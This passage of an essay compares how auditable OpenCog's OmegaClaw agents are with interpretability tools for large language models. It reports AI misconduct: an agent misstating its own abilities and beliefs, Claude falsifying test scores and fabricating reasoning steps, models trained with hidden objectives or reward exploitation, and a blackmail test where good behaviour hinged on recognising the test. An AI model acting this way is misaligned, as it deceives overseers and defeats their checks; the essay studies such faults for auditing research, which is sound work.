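Only the second row is correct. In the other five, the network misreads every digit but scores 100% on the training data. The addition rule is correct, and a trace would show a valid sum such as "3 + 2 = 5", so someone who checked only the trace and the total would find no fault. The error appears when the system gets a new combination, a 4 and a 6, and doesn't output 10.

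Adding that combination to the training data would remove all five wrong solutions, as would adding two images of a 1 with a total of 2. A person could also label some of the digits directly. In a small example like this, one can list the shortcuts and choose data that rule them out. This is much harder for concepts like "safe" or "honest", which have no complete list of cases.

Marconato and colleagues showed that the possible shortcuts depend on the rules, the training objective and the design of the network, as well as the training data. They tested several remedies and concluded that the problem is hard to deal with. They thought this cast doubt on how interpretable such mixed systems are.

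OmegaClaw doesn't currently learn this way, because it uses ordinary language models whose weights stay fixed while it runs. But Goertzel told Shapira he wants to retrain part of the language model with another learning method, so that its weights can adapt as the agent interacts with people. If that training rewarded correct conclusions without checking the atoms behind them, it could encourage reasoning shortcuts. To rule these out, someone would have to check what the atoms referred to as well as whether the agent's answers were correct, preferably in situations unlike those in training.

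### Seven beliefs that an agent held about itself

Max Botnick, the first agent built with OmegaClaw, runs on SingularityNET's internal chat server. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel recounts that Hammer had Max audit its beliefs about itself, and Max explicitly wrote down seven. A colleague called Kevin then challenged the list, and according to Goertzel, five turned out to be inflated, which Max's own check had missed.

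Goertzel attributes this to compartmentalization. The information that would have exposed an inflated belief was in a different part of Max's memory from the belief itself. Goertzel doesn't list the seven beliefs, but to take an invented example, one context might contain "I can reliably search the web" and another a record of ten failed searches. Neither would look wrong until someone compared the two.

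The post gives inconsistent figures for the audit. Max first wrote that five of the seven beliefs were inflated and that only Kevin's challenge had caught them. It later wrote that its own audit had caught none of seven and that Kevin had caught two of seven. Kevin may have found only two of the five, but then it is unclear how anyone discovered the other three. Max could also have been counting all seven beliefs as inflated in the later message. Goertzel quotes both messages without reconciling them.

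The difference affects the mathematics in the same post. Goertzel had used several language models to produce a paper on honesty in intelligent systems, and Max objected that a system can't correct a fault it can't detect. Goertzel agreed and added an upper bound on the system's total dishonesty:

```
H ≤ (ε + K + 2λζ) / (λθ − B)
```

In the denominator, θ is the share of hidden faults that audits expose, λ is the penalty for dishonesty, and B reflects the cost of honest repair. The bound applies only when λθ is greater than B. If audits expose no hidden faults, θ is 0 and no penalty is large enough to meet this condition.

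Max put θ at 2/7, or about 0.286, after Kevin's challenge, which means λ has to be more than 3.5 times B. If Kevin exposed two out of five faults, θ is 0.4 and λ has to be more than 2.5 times B. If he exposed all five, θ is 1 and λ only has to exceed B. Max's messages applied the theorem with an exact-looking value for θ, but that value depends on which account of the audit is right.

Max expressed another mistaken belief about itself during the conversation. When Goertzel sent it a Google Drive link to the paper, Max replied that it couldn't open such links. Goertzel objected that the link was an ordinary web address, and Max then managed to read the paper. Max's statement about its own abilities was easy to read but false, and it took Goertzel's objection to correct it.

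Max proposed scheduled audits that would compare beliefs from different contexts even when the agent had noticed no inconsistency. The agent's existing check compared stored memories with records of the events they described, which can reveal an inaccurate memory but not a contradiction between two memories.

A few days later, Goertzel asked Max whether it could put these ideas into its code. Max replied that it had already built several components, including one that forces comparisons between contexts, but they weren't running in its continuous loop. It described the scheduled audit system as "validated but dormant". This fits poorly with the claim in the post's subtitle that the agent "reprogrammed itself accordingly". Goertzel also claimed that Max had matched the theorem's terms to processes "actually running" in its mind, but some of those terms corresponded to Max's draft of the new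 audit.

Language models are also good at matching the terms of a mathematical paper to a list of software components. Someone would have to compare Max's messages with its files and log to establish that it was describing its own workings accurately. Goertzel, who leads the project, relies mainly on the messages. His anecdote is interesting, but it doesn't measure how accurately OmegaClaw agents describe their own workings.

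The story shows one practical benefit of explicit beliefs. Max had written down its beliefs about itself as seven separate statements, so Kevin could challenge them one at a time. But writing them down didn't make them accurate, and Max failed to notice what was wrong even though it had access to its entire memory.

A program that looked for contradictions might do better if the language model used consistent names. If the model called the same tool "web search" in one atom and "Tavily" in another, the program would have no basis for comparing the two atoms. This is the reverse of Davis's worry about Cyc, which was that different authors might use the same symbol in different ways.

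### When the agent rewrites its own code

MeTTa's designers intended its programs to modify themselves. Goertzel says a user can suggest an improvement to OmegaClaw's memory or reasoning, and the agent can rewrite its code during the conversation. The agent has sometimes misunderstood what people wanted, and it has occasionally changed its code so badly that it stopped working.

The developers responded by having the agent clone itself and try each change on the clone first. This is a sensible way to catch changes that break the program, but it is less likely to catch changes that make the program harder to audit.

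For instance, an agent trying to save memory might stop storing statements with a confidence below 0.5. Its clone would still run, and might answer test questions slightly faster. But it would no longer record the low-confidence guesses behind some later conclusions, and nobody would notice they were missing until an investigator needed them.

An auditor therefore has to know which version of the code was running when the agent made a decision. Developers could keep every version, because if 200 lines take up about 10 kilobytes, a thousand versions would need only 10 megabytes. A programmer could also compare two versions and see exactly which lines had changed, which is one of the clearest advantages of OmegaClaw's explicit code. Retraining a language model, by contrast, may change billions of weights, and an auditor would learn almost nothing from a list of those changes.

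The records must be kept where the agent can't alter them, because it can run commands and write files. An agent tidying its disk could delete them without intending to deceive anyone. The developers' guide warns that anyone who joins an unattended chat channel gets full access to the agent and to whatever permissions it has on its owner's computer. A stranger could then add false atoms, which would look like any others unless the agent recorded who had supplied them.

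Goertzel also told Shapira that he had found mathematical ways to keep a system's goals stable while it modifies itself, but only above a certain level of intelligence. He had not been able to prove this for a system at roughly human level. People would therefore have to rely on tests and inspection at the stage when they would most want to check an agent's changes.

His proposal in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* would make some of this easier. Groups of OmegaClaw agents would add one new mechanism at a time, compare the result with the previous version, and keep the change, set it aside or reject it. A new component could run alongside the old one without controlling anything until it had been shown to work. In one test environment, a fixed program would decide what the agents were allowed to do, and no learned component could bypass it.

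Before an important action, the agents could also be required to record what they expect to happen. The test environment would then return an authenticated receipt showing what happened, which would give auditors evidence from a source other than the language model. Goertzel says his team is building the system and trying out preliminary versions, but he presents its benefits as a hypothesis.

He also says OmegaClaw's developers are gradually moving control from the language model to the Atomspace. If they succeed, more of the steps in the walnut cake example would appear in a trace, including the choice of premises. But something, probably the language model, would still have to turn "Ana eats only vegan cakes" into a statement.

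### Neural networks behind an Atomspace interface

In Hyperon, programs get information by querying a *space*. An Atomspace is one kind of space, but developers can also give a neural network the same interface. Hyperon's designers call the result a *neural space*. A reasoning program can use the network without depending on how the network works.

Suppose the veterinary clinic from earlier has a database of patients and a neural network that identifies animals in photographs. In simplified notation, a program could find out Tom's species from either of them:

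```
(match &records (species Tom $x) $x)
(match &photos  (species Tom $x) $x)
```

The first query searches stored atoms, and the second runs the network on Tom's photograph. Both might return `rabbit`, and the reasoning program can use either answer in the same way.

The first answer comes from an atom that someone can look up, trace to the person who entered it and correct. For the second, there may be no stored atom about Tom, because the network calculates the answer when the query arrives. An auditor can test the network on any number of photographs, but can't list everything it would call a rabbit. To correct a mistake, developers would have to retrain the network or add an exception for Tom.

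OmegaClaw has a similar arrangement called *Module Spaces*. Goertzel writes that a module can be symbolic or neural, written by hand or learned, and that other components reach it through a "typed" interface. The types could guarantee that the photograph module returns a species rather than a date, but not that the species is correct.

A common interface makes some checks easier. Software can record every query and answer, run two modules on the same photographs and flag cases where they disagree. Developers can also replace a network with a better one without changing the rest of the system. None of this requires understanding the network's weights.

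The interface becomes misleading if the program stores the network's answer as an ordinary atom without recording its source. "Tom is a rabbit" would look the same whether a vet had examined Tom or a network had classified a blurry photograph. If the atom includes its source, the auditor can trace it to the network but would still have to examine the network itself.

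## What interpretability tools recover from a large language model

Researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere have built tools that translate parts of a neural network's activity into named items, so people can examine a network without reading its raw weights. OpenCog's Atoms should therefore be compared with those items rather than with the weights.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

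A natural first step is to pick one unit, or *neuron*, and note which texts activate it. This usually fails in a language model because one neuron responds to several unrelated subjects. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives a likely reason as *superposition*, in which a model spreads each concept over many neurons because it has to represent more concepts than it has neurons.

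In an invented network, two neurons represent three subjects. "Rabbits" raises the first neuron's activation, "taxes" raises the second's, and "rain" raises both, in the proportion 0.6 to 0.8. If the first neuron's activation is 3, the text could be about rabbits or rain, so a reader has to look at both neurons together. A real model has far too many neurons and concepts for anyone to do this by eye.

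A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that researchers train to do it. Its first layer converts the model's activity into a long list of numbers, one for each *feature*, and most of these numbers are zero. A feature is a pattern of activity across neurons, like the 0.6 and 0.8 for rain. The second layer multiplies each pattern by its number and adds up the results, trying to rebuild the original activity. Training minimizes this quantity:

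```
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)
```

Here x is the model's activity, x̂ is its reconstruction, and each f is the strength of one feature. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by the constant λ. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula, which I have simplified only by giving every pattern a length of 1.

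Suppose the two neurons are at 3 and 4. "Rain" with a strength of 5 rebuilds this exactly, and so does "rabbits" at 3 plus "taxes" at 4. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 for the first explanation and 0.7 for the second, so training favors "rain". This is usually sensible, since most sentences involve only a few of the concepts a model represents. But if the sentence was about a tax on pet rabbits, the explanation with the lower penalty is wrong, and the loss would not reveal the error.

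The penalty also makes the copy slightly inaccurate. Lowering the strength of "rain" from 5 to 4.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.005, so the autoencoder does better with the less accurate copy.

Templeton and colleagues applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at each *token*, a word or piece of a word. The features covered famous people, cities, deception and errors in code, and many responded to the same idea in different languages and in images.

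The rebuilt activity accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the original, so up to 35% could be unexplained. About 65% of the features in the largest set were "dead", meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. One person working full time would need roughly 16 years to read the remaining 12 million or so features at ten seconds each.

Templeton and colleagues warned against inferring too much from features for lying or seeking power. A model needs some representation of lying to understand a novel about a liar, so finding the feature doesn't show that the model lies. Likewise, finding an atom for lying in an Atomspace doesn't show that the system lies.

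### Whether the labels fit

The best-known feature from the 2024 work has the label "Golden Gate Bridge". When it is most active, the text is almost always about the bridge. At lower activation levels, it also responds to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues checked this by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 pieces of text matched the label.

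*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique from the same year, pointed out that the ratings look much worse if one counts every time the feature is active, because the text usually had nothing to do with the bridge. The critic estimated by eye that the label was accurate for less than 10% of the feature's activity, and compared the label to calling water "the drowning liquid".

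This matters if someone wants to use a feature as an alarm. A feature labeled "code error" might respond strongly to real errors and weakly to many harmless things. An alarm that goes off whenever the feature responds at all will produce too many false warnings, and one with a high threshold will miss some errors. An auditor can test the label as a prediction, as with the learned word category C17. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the critic suggested searching a large body of text for the exact words "Golden Gate Bridge" and checking how often the feature fails to respond.

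Average scores for labels can hide this problem. In a 2025 post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues noted that the usual average gives every feature the same weight, however often it is active. Suppose nine features have accurate labels, each scoring 0.9, and each feature is active once per thousand tokens. A tenth feature's label scores 0.2, but the feature is active 500 times per thousand tokens. The plain average is 0.83. Weighting each feature by how often it is active gives 0.21, which better describes what a reader would find at a random point in a text.

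The list of features may also depend on how researchers trained the autoencoder. The critic took 22 safety-related features from the set of 1 million features and looked for them among the published features from the set of 34 million. Only 7 reappeared in a related form. A commenter replied that Anthropic's published list was probably incomplete, so some of the other 15 may exist too. The comparison still shows that it is hard for an outsider to confirm that an autoencoder has no feature for a given concept.

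Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check a sparse autoencoder's results against. So Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial data from features they had chosen themselves. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Recovering features from real models may be easier or harder.

### A test against a simpler tool

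Smith and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders found a model's concepts, they should help with a practical task. They tested this on detecting harmful requests, using Google's Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights. Some harmful requests came with *jailbreaks*, extra text meant to trick a model into complying. Some harmless requests were disguised as harmful ones, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The final test used jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

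The rival method was a *linear probe*, one of the simplest such tools. Researchers record the model's activity on harmful and harmless requests, and a program finds the weighted sum of neurons that best separates the two. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single feature from the autoencoder could separate even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

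A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity also did worse on the new jailbreaks than one trained on the original activity. The autoencoder had apparently discarded information about harmful intent, so even a careful reading of its features could not recover that information.

The features did help the team find a fault in its data. The harmful and harmless requests differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket, so a probe could have learned to detect the formatting instead of the harm. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, obtained similar results with simpler methods. Smith and colleagues decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though they still thought them useful for exploring strange behavior.

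A probe can detect only concepts that someone has already thought of and collected examples of. Researchers hoped autoencoders would reveal concepts nobody had thought to look for, but the harmful-request test measured this ability only indirectly.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses *attribution graphs* to study how a model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of active features doesn't explain. The graphs connect features with arrows that show how much each one influences the next.

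To make a graph, the researchers first train a more readable stand-in for part of the model. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and processing layers, which work on the information at each token. The stand-in replaces the processing layers with features, 30 million of them for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The strength of an arrow from one feature to a later one is the earlier feature's activity multiplied by a connection weight. If "Texas" has an activity of 4 and its connection to "say Austin" has a weight of 0.5 (both numbers are invented), the arrow contributes 2. A feature's total input is the sum of all the arrows into it.

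In the best-known example, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed a "Dallas" group of features activating a "Texas" group, which combined with a "capital" group to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", which might reflect a memorized answer. The model was using both routes at once.

The researchers tested the graph by changing the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it produced words that weren't capitals. When they replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, recorded from a question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the same kind of evidence as replaying the virtual dog's decision with less attention on the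 tree.

In another case, a graph showed that Claude, given a target answer to a problem, had worked backward from it and made up an intermediate value that would lead there. Its written solution looked like an ordinary calculation. OmegaClaw's stated reasons could be inaccurate in the same way.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published examples from that quarter and say that even these capture only a small part of what the model does.

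One problem is that the stand-in doesn't always match the original model. Ameisen and colleagues' largest stand-in for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test left out tokens the original predicted easily, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add an *error node* wherever the two models differ, so that the totals match again. But nobody can interpret an error node, and it has no incoming arrows, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

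The graphs also copy the attention layers' behavior from the original model without explaining it. They show what information moved from one token to another, but not why. A log of the virtual dog's inferences has a similar gap if it omits the ECAN values, but ECAN's formulas are available to fill it. The 2025 method still lacked corresponding tools for language models.

The next problem is size, because a graph for a short prompt can have millions of arrows. The software removes the weakest parts, which cuts the number of nodes to about a tenth but loses about 20% of the behavior explained. The reduced graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, a trained person can often spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in an hour or two.

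The LessWrong post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes an attempt to automate this reading with software that groups features by how they respond to a set of test prompts. On two examples about capital cities, a common example in the field, its simplified graphs had an average "replacement" score of 0.53. This score measures the share of influence on the answer that passes through features rather than error nodes, so nearly half of the influence was still unreadable.

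A graph can also predict the right output while misrepresenting how the model produced it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) studied this in small logical networks whose workings were known. The stand-in sometimes replaced a chain of several steps with a set of direct connections, because the shorter version had a lower sparsity penalty. For the Dallas question, the graph would show only the shortcut to Austin even if the model had gone through Texas. The paper found preliminary signs of the same problem in real language models.

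Changing the original model catches some of these mistakes, but not every change is an independent test. Lindsey and colleagues explain that for some changes, the method guarantees that the features will respond as the graph predicts. They therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output, such as the switch from Austin to Sacramento.

### Words a model is ready to say

Anthropic's more recent work avoids the problem of naming features by starting with the names. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a pattern of activity for each word in Claude's vocabulary that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, calculates the following average for each layer:

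```
J = average of  ∂(final activity, here or later) / ∂(activity here)
```

The fraction measures how much the model's final activity changes when its activity at an earlier layer changes slightly. J is the average of this fraction over 1,000 texts, so it reflects what a pattern generally leads the model to say rather than its effect in one sentence. Multiplying the current activity at that layer by J and passing the result through the model's output step gives every word a score, and the highest-scoring words are the reading.

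Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the reading, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the spider pattern with the one for "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. Replacing the "France" pattern with the one for "China" changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency.

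To measure how much these patterns affect Claude's answers, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then replaced the word pattern for its choice with another item's before it answered. The new item was then among Claude's five most likely answers 88% of the time. They also divided Claude's full representation of each item into the part that the word patterns could express and the rest. The expressible part was only 6–7% of the representation, but swapping it worked 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the rest.

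A small, readable part of the activity seems to control what the model can report, though most of the processing happens in the unreadable part. With the word patterns suppressed, Claude wrote fluently and classified sentiment about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. When the pattern for "Spanish" was swapped for the one for "French" as Claude read a Spanish passage, it said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. When asked to continue the passage, however, it wrote good Spanish. An auditor who edits the readable version of a fact may therefore leave another version that still affects the model's output. Cyc has a milder form of this problem because it stores some knowledge in several forms, but its developers can list those forms.

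The words in a lens reading can also be ambiguous. When Claude Opus 4.6 falsified a file of test scores during an audit, the reading included "manipulation" as the model typed the numbers. Anthropic takes this as a sign of the model's intentions. But programmers also use "data manipulation" to mean ordinary editing, and the word alone doesn't show which sense applied. In this case, the falsified file was enough evidence of manipulation in the dishonest sense. The lens can also name only concepts that match a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model.

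Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language-model interpretability team, independently replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights.

### Looking for faults that someone planted

Examples like the spider show that a tool can find something, but not how often it would miss a dangerous fault. Researchers can measure this by training a model to have a fault and giving the model to auditors who don't know what the fault is.

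In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training. Four teams investigated the model, and three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tried to provoke revealing behavior, so the result doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a larger test of this kind. They trained 56 models to have hidden behaviors that the models don't admit to when asked, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. An AI agent then audited each model with different sets of tools. According to the abstract, how well the tools performed on their own differed from how effective they were when the agent used them.

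Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an invented scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did, but the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" before the model wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed the internal patterns behind these words and others like them, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. This worrying result suggests that its good behavior depended partly on recognizing the test, which nobody could have learned from its answers.

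A search that finds nothing is much less informative than one that finds something. As an invented example, suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain dangerous fault, and their tools would detect it 25% of the time, with no false alarms. If the tools find nothing, the chance falls only to about 7.7%. If the tools could detect the fault 90% of the time, it would fall to about 1.1%. Lindsey and colleagues say of their own method that finding no problem should change people's minds only modestly.

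### Features and atoms side by side

Learned atoms and extracted features have more in common than the contrast between "explicit" and "black box" suggests:

| | Learned atoms | Extracted features |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Category C17, containing "big" and "fast" | A pattern labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" |
| Number | 23.4 million word patterns in Vepstas's main dataset | Up to 34 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them dead |
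| Source of the name | A code, or a person who reads the members | A person or language model that reads examples |
| Test by alteration | Delete or edit the atom and rerun | Suppress or swap the feature and rerun |
| Effect of changing the learning settings | A different parser | A different description of the same network |
| Missing from a complete list | The code and the order in which it uses atoms | Activity that the features don't rebuild |

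The settings row contains the main advantage for OpenCog's proponents. When Vepstas loosened the cutoff for merging words, the new categories changed how the software parsed sentences, because the parser uses those categories. If Anthropic trained another autoencoder with a different λ, it would get different features, but Claude's answers would stay the same. The symbolic system computes with its atoms, while features are researchers' approximation of what the network computes with and always leave out part of its activity.

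An auditor who exports every atom knows that PLN has no other stored beliefs to draw on, though they still need the code and the importance values to predict what it will do. Reading every feature of a network doesn't give the same assurance, because the features can leave out information that a safety auditor would want, as they did with harmful requests.

The advantage doesn't extend to names. An atom called "safe" can be just as misleading as a feature with that label, as McDermott's renaming test shows. In some ways, researchers now test feature names more thoroughly than atom names. They measure how often a feature activates on text that doesn't fit its name, and change the feature's activation to see whether the output changes as the name implies. OpenCog's developers could run the same tests on atoms with less effort and no error nodes. Where a language model writes the atoms, as in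 OmegaClaw, an auditor still has to deal with the unexplained part of the network.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that neural networks are no less interpretable than symbolic AI, because the apparent clarity of symbolic models comes from the names people give their variables. The strongest reply is that some of the clarity survives without the names. If every name in Bob's Atomspace became a random code, his expected welcome at the party would still depend on two links, two group sizes and a formula that anyone can check by hand. The Dallas graph, by contrast, would be hundreds of anonymous nodes without its labels, and some of those nodes stand for the method's own errors. The reply is most convincing for short inferences, and much less so when a conclusion depends on a thousand machine-made links and on which of them were in focus.

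The systems in this comparison also have very different abilities. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, writes rhyming poems and solves problems in several languages. Vepstas's grammar agreed only moderately with a hand-written dictionary on sentences spoken to children, and ROCCA collected diamonds in a simplified game. Claude is hard to interpret partly because it stores so much knowledge, and an Atomspace would have to store as much to match it. A neural network that could do only what ROCCA does might be small enough to test exhaustively.

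Neural networks have received far more attention from interpretability researchers than OpenCog has. According to Neuronpedia, a site that publishes interpretability tools and data, people from five organizations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, worked together on reproducing and extending attribution graphs alone. The OpenCog studies by Vepstas, Geisweiller and Harrigan's group measured what their software could do, but not whether an auditor could find a fault in it. The OpenCog project could begin to close this gap with an inexpensive experiment. Someone could plant false links in a copy of a large Atomspace, some obvious and some harmful only in combination, and count how many a team of auditors finds in a week.
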